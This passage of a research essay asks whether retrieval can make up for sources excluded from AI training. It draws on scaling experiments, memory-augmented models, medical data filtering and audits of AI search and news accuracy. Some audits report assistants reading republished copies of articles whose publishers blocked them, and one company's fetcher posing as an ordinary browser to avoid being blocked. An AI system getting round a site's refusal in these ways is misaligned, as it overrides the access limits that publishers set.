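Smaller models gain more from retrieval only when the gain is measured in perplexity. In accuracy, larger and more heavily trained models gain more. Singh and colleagues found this on all six multiple-choice benchmarks for which they refitted the law to error rates. On ARC Challenge, according to the fitted exponents, ten times as much training per parameter reduced the perplexity gain by about 31% but multiplied the accuracy gain by more than six.

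The reversal appears once the measure compares the correct answer with the wrong ones. This is probably because a passage about the right topic makes several options more likely in a small model, while a larger model can identify which option the passage supports.

Fang and colleagues tested much larger models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured the benefit of retrieval by estimating how much more training computation a model without retrieval would need to match one with it.

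| Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average is 4.9 times. This is not directly comparable with σ, because the extra computation would go toward a larger model as well as more text.

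In this range the accuracy gain shrinks as models get larger, from 11.9 points to 5.6, whereas Singh and colleagues saw it grow with size up to 3 billion parameters. Both results could be right if retrieval helps mid-sized models most, because a very small model can't use the passages well and a very large one can already answer many of the questions without them. Shao and colleagues observed the rise at the low end of this pattern. On MMLU, retrieval did almost nothing for the weak Pythia models but helped the better trained OLMo models.

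Scores in medical subjects were among those that rose most. For the model with 6.4 billion parameters, the full store added 21.1 points in medical genetics, 16.9 in virology and 16.6 in college medicine. The exam questions in these subjects test established knowledge that many sources cover, so they are more like the aspirin question than a question about a finding published in only one journal.

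### Facts that only one source has

The experiments by Singh and colleagues could hardly have measured the value of a fact that appears on a single page. The deduplicated version of DCLM that Fang and colleagues used has 765 billion tokens, so a random sample of 20 billion would have less than a 3% chance of containing any given page. When Singh and colleagues inspected the passages their system retrieved for factual questions, many were on the right topic but lacked the name or date needed to answer. The share of exactly right answers barely varied on Natural Questions or on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, so they could not fit an accuracy law for either.

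Fang and colleagues come closer to testing this. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 different stores to retrieve from and asked it the SimpleQA questions. Without retrieval, it got only 1.5% right.

| Contents of the store | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, in a widely used 2023 version | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia from 2025, with tables and information boxes better preserved | 69.0% |
| The same, plus over a trillion tokens from other sources | 73.7% |
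| 2025 Wikipedia, plus the other pages that the question writers cited | 85.2% |

Adding the cited pages raised the score by 16.2 points, while adding a trillion tokens of other text raised it by 4.7. Few of the cited pages were in Common Crawl, so, like excluded sources, they were mostly absent from the usual training material. This is good evidence that retrieval can supply rare facts a model had little chance to learn, and equally good evidence that no amount of general web text makes up for the right page if the store lacks it too. The difference between the two versions of Wikipedia also shows that a system permitted to read a page can still miss a fact if the text-extraction software drops the table containing it.

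Teaching a model obscure facts through training takes a great deal of text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. It got 7.4% right. Training it repeatedly on the relevant articles raised this to 15.9%. The researchers then had the model rewrite the articles in many ways, producing about 4 billion words, and training on these raised its score to 66.3%. The original model scored about the same, 65.9%, when given the right article in its prompt. When they applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens, the model scored only 23.5% on the full SimpleQA set. For obscure facts, then, a system that reliably finds the right page easily passes the weak test against a model of this size.

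It is unclear whether the small novelty premium also holds for such facts, though it probably does for a small model. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters without the documents relevant to some quiz questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model could seldom answer them.

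Whether a model has already trained on a retrieved page may matter more for a large model than for a small one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any model gets 90% of a set of questions right with the correct page in its prompt. Without the page, a small model might get 5% if it has trained on the page and 3% if it has not, so reading the page adds 85 or 87 points, nearly the same either way. A large model might get 60% without the page if it has trained on it, but only 5% if it has not. Reading then adds 30 or 85 points, and most of the benefit of a new page comes from its novelty. The best models that Calderon and colleagues tested are closer to the large model in this example, because they had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts and could recall most of them.

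Both versions of the large model reach 90% once they have the page, so a large novelty premium would not by itself count against the replacement claim. It would make a failed search much more harmful, though, because in this example the model that never trained on the page would score 55 points lower whenever the search missed it. To measure the real difference, researchers would have to take facts that occur in exactly one document, train two large models that differ only in whether they were trained on those documents, and test both with and without the documents in the store.

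## What a retrieved passage does not restore

The second premise of the replacement claim is that a retrieved passage can restore whatever a model loses when a source is excluded from training. A passage can restore a fact, such as an age limit for starting aspirin. But a model that trains on medical journals may also gain the background understanding it needs to interpret a sentence about "net benefit", and the judgement to decide how far to rely on that sentence given everything else written on the subject. The premise looks most plausible if facts can be separated from the rest of what a model learns, and researchers at Cornell University have built models that separate them.

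### Models that keep facts outside the weights

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes models that store facts about people, places and works in a database instead of in their weights. These are now called limited memory language models, or LMLMs.

The training text was about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on those examples marked the rest. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, for example (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. The database holds 54.6 million facts. In the modified training text, a query comes before each value, so "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for his birth date, then the date, then the rest of the sentence.

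LMLM training differs from ordinary pretraining in that it skips the looked-up values. If M is the set of positions that hold those values, the training program minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over every position t that is not in M.

During training, the model can use the birth date to predict the rest of the sentence, but the date itself doesn't count towards the loss, so no adjustment makes it more probable. The query does count, so the model learns to write one wherever a birth date belongs. After training, when the model writes a query, the system inserts the value of the closest match in the database and the model continues from there.

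An LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0. The LMLM scored 12.8 with its database switched off.

The fact table suits birth dates better than medical advice. Whether a person should take aspirin depends on age, past heart attacks and bleeding risk, which do not fit easily into one relation and one value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only facts about entities and that complex reasoning remains an open problem.

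*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a learned index, so any short stretch of text can now be a stored fact. The model produces a marker instead of writing its query in words, and the list of numbers it has computed at that point serves as the query. The system finds the stored fact whose list is most similar to the query and inserts its text.

The model has to learn to produce useful lists. For each marked fact in the training text, a small annotating model writes a question that the fact answers. A second term in the loss then pulls the list at the marker towards the list for its own question and away from the lists for other questions:

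total loss = prediction loss + 0.25 × matching loss.

After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus and saved the list at every marker with the fact that follows it. Wikipedia alone produced 240 million entries.

The table gives results for models with 360 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text.

| Score | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store switched off |
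|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| PopQA (rarely viewed subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Average of five language-understanding tests | 55.0 | 55.1 | – |

Co-LMLM, a very small model, scored about as well on SimpleQA Verified as GPT-4o mini did on the public leaderboard, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But ordinary retrieval also helps a small model a great deal. With four Wikipedia passages in its prompt, the ordinary model scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, higher than Co-LMLM, but only 15.3 on SimpleQA Verified.

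Feldman and colleagues taught Co-LMLM about 200 invented authors, then deleted the stored entries for 5% of the material. In a statistical test, its answers about the deleted material were indistinguishable from those of a model that had never trained on it, and the deletion did not harm its other knowledge. A training method for removing the same knowledge from an ordinary model damaged that model's other answers.

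So a model can do without many facts in its weights and still handle language about as well as before. But both kinds of model trained on the articles that the facts came from, with only the values left out of the loss. They could still learn from the rest of every sentence, including how writers explain a subject and what they usually mention next, whereas an opt-out removes the whole article. The five language-understanding tests cover common sense and school science, so they would also be weak evidence of how well a model can read a medical journal.

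### Knowing that there is something to look up

Suppose the 67-year-old asks what dose of aspirin to take. A model trained mostly on older pages may search for the usual dose and find it. The article advising against starting aspirin at her age would change the answer, but her question doesn't mention an age limit, so to search for one, the model needs prior information that one might exist.

Co-LMLM sometimes fails in this way even though it learns when to query during training. When asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but never the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before the answer produced the right name. On SimpleQA Verified, forced lookups raised the score from 21.7 to 27.6. On PopQA they corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong, so looking everything up is not a complete solution.

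Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, tested more directly how background knowledge affects a search. They generated two matching collections of over 6,000 documents. One uses real names, and the other consistently replaces them with invented ones: Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between documents are otherwise the same. A model can use what it learned about Hinton in training, but it learned nothing about Ardent.

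Each question requires facts from two to four documents. Without documents, the six models tested scored about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and about zero on the invented-world questions. One round of retrieval improved both scores but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search found fewer of the right documents for the invented-world questions. A model that already has some of the facts can also fill in what the search missed.

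In another task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. They succeeded more often with real names, by about 30 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and about 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Letting them read the pages as well as the links narrowed these gaps by only 9.3 and 7.0 points. With real names, a model looking for the Brussels area can guess that a page about Ghent will lead there because both are in Belgium, even if no page it has visited mentions Belgium.

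Knowledge from training therefore helps a model find a source. An assistant trained without the debate about aspirin and bleeding faces a similar problem to a model searching for Ardent, though probably a less extreme one, since it will have seen the words "aspirin" and "bleeding" before.

### The background needed to read a specialist passage

Suppose the search succeeds and the article says that aspirin has "no net benefit" for people of the woman's age. The phrase means that the harm from bleeding cancels out the benefit of preventing heart attacks. A model without the background might wrongly tell her that aspirin does not prevent heart attacks, which could mislead someone who has already had one.

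In *SynthWorlds*, the gap disappeared when Gu and colleagues gave models all the right documents along with some irrelevant ones, and the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or slightly better, perhaps because they had no memorized facts about the invented names to interfere with the text. This is good evidence that a model can read about people and places that were absent from its training data. But the researchers changed only names and dates. The models had still learned what a university is and how a city can be named after a person, so the experiment does not test whether a model can read text whose specialist vocabulary it never learned.

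O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained without certain biology topics could still answer questions about them when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so this tests looking up an answer more than understanding a difficult text.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that training on a field helps a model read text from that field. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that medically specialised models made better use of retrieved textbook passages than general models did, meaning that their accuracy with the source in the prompt (u) was higher. But specialised models can differ from general ones in more than the medical text they trained on, so part of the advantage may have another cause.

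*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested two models of 4 billion parameters, one general and one with further medical training, each with and without retrieved passages. The medical training added 6.8 percentage points, bringing accuracy to 53.3%. The passages, which came from explanations of medical exam answers, produced no significant gain in either model. The specialised model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points with retrieval, a change small enough to be chance.

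Buskila concludes that at this size, medical knowledge in the weights matters more than medical knowledge in the prompt. That is fair for this system, but when retrieval fails, total accuracy does not show whether the passages lacked the answer or the model could not use them. Fang and colleagues got much larger gains from retrieval in medical subjects with a 6.4-billion-parameter model, so it would be a mistake to generalise Buskila's result to all medical retrieval.

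In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed almost all medical content from the training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to common health questions were often confused as well as wrong. One model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another answered that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The models could still distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

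One retrieved article seems unlikely to fully repair a model in this state, though Rathi and Radford did not report trying it. Publishers' opt-outs are also far milder than this filtering. The most damaging filter removed medical words and phrases wherever they appeared, even in documents about other subjects. Removing only whole medical documents, which is closer to what an opt-out does, harmed the answers less. Even that filter aimed to remove every medical document, whereas most medical pages on the web do not refuse training.

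No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with and one without the journals in a field that refuse AI training, and give both the same difficult passages from those journals. The questions would have to require understanding the passage, so that a model that could only copy a phrase from it would fail.

### Judgement formed across many articles

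A doctor who has followed the research on aspirin for years knows more than the current advice. The doctor may remember that earlier trials looked more favourable, that patients in later trials were already taking other drugs to protect their hearts, and that bleeding becomes more dangerous with age. This knowledge helps with a patient whom the retrieved article does not quite describe, such as a woman of 59 with a strong family history of heart disease. If a model gains anything similar from training on thousands of articles, retrieving one of them will not supply it.

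There appears to be no direct test of this loss. Fan and colleagues saw a small gain on PubMedQA, which may have been chance. If it was not, it could reflect better judgement of evidence or just familiarity with how abstracts are written.

In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared training on a large body of text with retrieving a few pieces of it. They trained an additional 1-billion-parameter module to imitate the next-word predictions of a kNN-LM store built from Wikipedia. Models with the module answered factual questions better than the same models with five retrieved passages. In one example, the retrieved passages contained the right answer, but other details in them led the model to a wrong one. The module makes information from the whole collection available at once, which is part of what judgement requires. But the benchmarks tested knowledge of facts, and a model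 could do well on them without being able to weigh one trial against another.

Judgement also includes noticing when a claim is odd. Suppose the supplement seller's page states that people over 60 gain the most from daily aspirin because their arteries are narrower. A model trained on a lot of medical text might give this a low probability, since claims like it rarely appear in reliable sources. Without that training, the model would have only the page's confident tone to judge by.

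The evidence on this is limited. Fan and colleagues found that filtered models did worse on claims altered to mislead them, but did not give those models passages to read. Although the experiments with invented names included no false documents, they suggest that familiarity can also interfere with reading, because remembered facts about real people sometimes seemed to distract models from the text. If the familiar view is out of date, as we have supposed for aspirin, the same sense that something is odd could make a model less likely to rely on the correct article.

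### What the rest of the corpus can teach

A defender of the replacement claim can reply that models could learn all of these skills from sources that allow training. Textbooks, encyclopaedias and hospital websites all explain what a net benefit is. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) measured how much a model learns about a skill from text that does not teach it directly.

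They trained models with some or all of the examples of a skill withheld. Let f be the share of the examples that remain, and let τ be what the rest of the corpus teaches, measured relative to what the skill's own examples add. For models that predict other text equally well,

odds of success = odds with all the examples × (f + τ) / (1 + τ).

This predicted the results well for escaping check in chess and for recalling capital cities. It fitted five of the six other skills they tested less closely, and one badly.

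Suppose, for example, that a fully trained model succeeds at a skill 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and that τ is 0.05. Removing 8% of the examples lowers success to 89%, removing 60% lowers it to 79%, and removing all of them lowers it to 30%. A field therefore has to withdraw nearly all its examples before the model loses most of the skill, which fits the small effects of real opt-outs on general benchmarks.

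Judgement also survived gaps in training in a chess experiment. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When a king was in check for the first time, these models ranked the legal replies nearly as well as ordinary models did. The legal reply they ranked highest was the move the player made in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for ordinary models. But such training did not reliably teach the rule that a player must get out of check. A related model, which had never learned from replies to check, put about half of its probability on moves that left the king in check. If medicine works similarly, the model would keep its general sense of a good treatment but lack a specific rule about age, which a retrieved passage can supply.

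Other results in the same study are less encouraging. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust, predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Only 18% of its attempts at short Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. As the chess models improved, the rest of the corpus contributed less, with τ falling from about 0.15 to 0.015, so lacking the examples became a greater disadvantage. Once the Rust documents returned, the model closed half the gap in predicting terms with about 2% of the training that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. But it did so by training on the documents, which an opt-out forbids. Marosi and Antal did not test whether reading a Rust manual in the prompt would have helped.

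The other part of the reply is that an assistant can search repeatedly and use longer prompts. It can look up "net benefit" when it meets the phrase, and it can put a whole review article in the prompt instead of a paragraph. When Gu and colleagues let models alternate between reasoning and searching, the advantage of real names, which started at about 20 points, shrank by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

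For background understanding, this reply seems largely right. Many sources explain the vocabulary of medicine, and a model can search for a term it identifies as unfamiliar. The exception is a small specialism whose few journals all refuse AI training, because its vocabulary may hardly appear anywhere else. Repeated searches also help a model work out what to look up, since one page on aspirin and bleeding will suggest the next query, but the first search still has to return something close to the subject.

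The reply works for judgement that somebody has already written down. A clinical guideline condenses many trials into a page of advice, and that page is enough for the 67-year-old. Where no such review exists, the assistant has to find and weigh the trials itself, and nobody knows how much training on the field's literature would help.

False claims are harder to deal with, because the assistant will check a claim only if something suggests it may be wrong. It could verify every sentence it retrieves, but that would take many more searches, and some of the pages it consulted might repeat the error.

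## Whether assistants find and report the right source

In the laboratory experiments, researchers picked the datastore and the system searched it for every question. An assistant on the live web has to decide to search, write a query that works, find the page in an index, fetch it, and report its contents correctly. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In the earlier arithmetic, a refused fetch lowers *a*, a failed search lowers *f*, and an incorrect report lowers *u*.

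### Deciding to search

Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't search for every question. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, asked the same question two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

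The aspirin question may be easier to get wrong in this way than one about a military raid, because nothing in its wording suggests that the answer has changed.

When a system searches and the sources are open, the gain can be very large, as it was when Fang and colleagues gave a model the pages behind SimpleQA's obscure questions. With news on the live web, it is harder to tell how much search helps. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading tools repeated such claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, as the tools adopted live search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

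NewsGuard presents this as a deterioration, but the share of good answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, if all the remaining answers rejected the false claim. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of bad answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Search seems to have made the chatbots answer more questions, both rightly and wrongly. But search can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity has searched the web since its launch in 2022, and Euronews (2025) reports that its rate of bad answers rose from zero to 46%.

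### Finding the page

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Google returned the original article among its first three results for every excerpt. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They seldom expressed doubt; ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles and signalled uncertainty 15 times.

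Permission to crawl often made no difference. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Google's Gemini to crawl their sites, but it gave only one completely correct answer. None of them blocked Copilot, but it declined more questions than it answered. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts.

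The task may explain some of these failures, because an assistant that turns an excerpt into a short query loses the exact wording that makes the excerpt easy to find. Few people use an assistant to trace quotations, the tools are nearly two years old, and the researchers ran each query once. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current assistant would miss the aspirin article. The result does show that a system can have access to a page and still not find it, so *a* and *f* have to be measured separately.

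### Relying on another company's index

An assistant can also miss a page because of a block aimed at a different company. Indexing the web is expensive, so an assistant's developer may rely on a search engine's index. Copilot, for example, uses pages collected by Bing's crawler. None of the publishers in the Tow Center's test blocked that crawler, probably because doing so at the time would have removed them from Bing as well.

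Claude depends on Brave's index, which leaves out sites that block Googlebot, as Fox points out. If a wrong setting at JAMA Network's hosting company blocked Googlebot, a user who asked Claude about aspirin would not get the journal's article from a search, even though the journal had not blocked Anthropic. If the user pasted in a link to the article, Claude could probably still read it, because Anthropic's own fetcher would visit the page and follow the site's rules for that fetcher.

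Checking one assistant's answer with another is also less independent than it looks if both use the same search index, because both may miss the same sources.

### Fetching and reading the page

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the page's address so that they didn't have to search for it. Between September and November 2026, the researchers put up test pages containing codes that no model could guess, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the developer of Grok) for the codes, and checked the server's log. A correct code meant that the model had received that part of the page. The log showed whether the system had fetched the page for that question or used a stored copy.

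Of the three companies' fetchers, only Anthropic's visibly requested robots.txt before reading a page. xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question, using addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. A site would have trouble recognising it, let alone blocking it, so *a* is probably higher for Grok than many publishers would like.

Some of a page's text may not reach the model even after a system fetches the page. None of the three systems could read text that a page loads with JavaScript, so a publisher that permits retrieval but loads its articles this way in effect blocks it. ElBermawy (2026) reports in *The New Readers* that one of the five leading newspapers in an audit sends crawlers a shell of 43 characters. OpenAI's fetcher also rejected Word documents and some other formats after downloading them. xAI's model received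 only the first half megabyte of a page, which should rarely matter, since the median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes.

All three companies keep copies of fetched pages and use them to answer other customers' questions. They mostly ignore a site's instructions about how long a copy stays valid.

| Chen and colleagues' tests | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
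| Time before answers reflect a changed page | From about 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |
| Typical delay on public pages with a constantly rising number | About 1 hour | About 11 hours | About 8 hours |
| Time before the system fetches a repaired page again | About 25 minutes | Not within 11 hours | Promptly, except after a "not found" error |

After OpenAI's system had fetched the new version of a page, about 60% of its answers still gave the old content. Google's system almost always gave the current content of the public pages.

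A day's delay matters a good deal for an earthquake's death toll but hardly matters for advice on aspirin, unless the journal has just corrected or retracted the article. Stored errors are a more general problem, because a good source that is unavailable for a few minutes can stay out of answers for hours.

### Reading a copy instead of the original

An assistant that cannot read an article may read a copy on another site instead. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), the Tow Center asked ChatGPT for the source of a quotation from a New York Times report on an endangered whale. The newspaper blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers, and ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from USA Today, which also blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Perplexity Pro, the paid version of Perplexity,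 cited republished versions for three of the ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, even though the Tribune had an agreement with Perplexity.

An assistant that reads a copy of a blocked article gets around the publisher's refusal, but a reader who only wants the facts loses little if the copy is faithful. Retellings can also supply the facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that most of the models tested relied on secondary sources for their correct answers. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 for 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for none. The paper suggests that these differences reflect compliance with the BBC's blocks as much as skill at searching.

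Such substitutes can raise *w*, but a copy may lack later corrections, and the system can't judge how careful the reporting was from the reputation of the site hosting the copy. If the JAMA article reached the model only as a copy on a supplement seller's page, a system that sensibly distrusted supplement sellers would discard good advice.

### Reporting what the page contains

The largest study of how assistants report the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

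They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

The 45% figure overstates how often a reader would come away with a false belief, because an answer with no links counted as having a sourcing problem even if everything in it was true. The 20% figure for accuracy is more relevant to whether retrieval can make up for missing training data, but it also comes from unusual conditions, since each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. That instruction can lead to errors. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from one of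 the station's satirical programmes as evidence.

Problems other than sourcing were most common for fast-changing stories. Journalists found them in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37%.

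More recently, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine factual claims. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages.

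Auditors often cannot tell whether an assistant misread a good page or never read it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the displayed citations are not a complete record of what a system retrieved. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models with search, and 7.2% of the answers had no citation. The researchers tried every cited address with a crawler that obeyed robots.txt and could open 58.3% of them.

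### Questions about false stories

Audits of false claims test how well chatbots both find and report sources. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That was down from 35% the previous August, though the claims and the list of chatbots had changed.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a different test, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also measured how often each kind of tool left a false story wholly unchallenged. Chatbots did this less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above search results did it more often. Google's summaries debunked most of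 the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context.

Chatbots and search engines cited state-linked sites at similar rates. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. They may have misled Claude, or few reliable outlets may have covered the stories it got wrong. NPR also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers on these topics once they enter its training data. If that holds for models that can search, it is evidence against the replacement claim under the strong test.

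Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, nearly tested the effect of adding one source. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a question just before publishing each fact-check, and asked it again afterwards. Over five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some of the corrected answers cited the new fact-check. Five of the six later errors repeated an earlier mistake. For example, two Gemini models still identified a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

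This suggests that retrieval can supply a correction within days. But other outlets may have debunked the same stories in the meantime, and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. Many of the errors concerned pictures and videos, which are hard to find with a text search. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact tested their developer interfaces, not their consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date.

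### What happens when a publisher blocks retrieval

Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, argued that refusals by good publishers push chatbots towards worse sources. They counted refusals but did not examine the chatbots' answers. Later studies have tallied which sites assistants cite.

For *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and looked in their answers for the BBC, which tries to keep AI companies out. ElBermawy's company, Goodie, sells a service that tracks brands in AI answers. It recorded 31 million citations between October 2025 and July 2026 and counted those to the New York Times, which refuses all the major AI crawlers.

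| Tool | Answers that used the BBC (IPPR) | Citations of the New York Times (ElBermawy) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 0 |
| Gemini | None | 0 |
| Perplexity | 36% | 4,303 |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | 8,007 |

Grok cited the New York Times 37,642 times, so blocking seems to work completely with some assistants and hardly at all with others. Licences also matter. IPPR found the Guardian, which has an agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Associated Press blocks OpenAI's crawlers but licenses its articles to the company, and ElBermawy found that ChatGPT made 80% of the citations of the agency.

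BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* seems to contradict this, because it found that 82.4% of the leading news sites that block OpenAI's search crawler still appear among AI citations. But it counts a site that appears once the same as one that appears a thousand times, so the figure is compatible with a large fall in citations, though probably not with a complete disappearance from every assistant.

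In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) found that blocking Perplexity from search and retrieval cut its visits to news and media sites by 46–48%, measured by the visitors it sent them. They combined monthly traffic estimates for 8,082 sites with old robots.txt files, leaving out blocks on training. They then compared the change in visitors from Perplexity after a site blocked it with the change at sites that had not blocked it. Following the same sites over time largely avoids confusing the effect of a block with differences in size, subject and reputation between sites that block and sites that don't.

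Much of the lost traffic went to similar sites. When the share of a site's peers that blocked Perplexity rose by ten percentage points, the site's visits from Perplexity rose by about 52% if the peers were similar in size, and about 17% if they had similar ratings for factual reporting. The sites still open to Perplexity became less reliable on average as reliable publishers blocked it, but the sites its users visited became only slightly less so. All five AI services in the study sent people to more factual sites, on average, than ordinary search did. Brewster and colleagues were therefore right to worry about the supply of sources, but ranking seems to offset much of the effect.

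However, Zhou and colleagues measured clicks, and an assistant can read a page that nobody clicks on. None of these studies shows whether answers became less accurate when a publisher blocked retrieval.

An experiment could measure how access to an article affects an assistant's answers if a few publishers agreed to take part. For each new article, they would randomly choose to let the assistant read it, block the assistant, or deliver the article through a licensed feed. Researchers would then ask the same assistant a question that the article answers, grade the reply, and check the server logs to see which pages it had fetched. Some articles should contain facts that nobody else has published and others facts that many sites repeat, since copies could hide the effect of a block. Using only articles newer than the model's training data would keep knowledge from training out of the comparison.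 Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,250 questions in each group, compared with the 30 that NPR and NewsGuard asked.

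## Whether a model follows the passage or its own belief

Even when the JAMA article is in the prompt, the model may repeat the old advice it learned in training. It should follow the article instead, but it should not drop good advice because a supplement seller's page contradicts it. To study how models choose, researchers deliberately create knowledge conflicts, in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They often call the answer a model would give from its weights alone its "belief".

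### Three kinds of conflict

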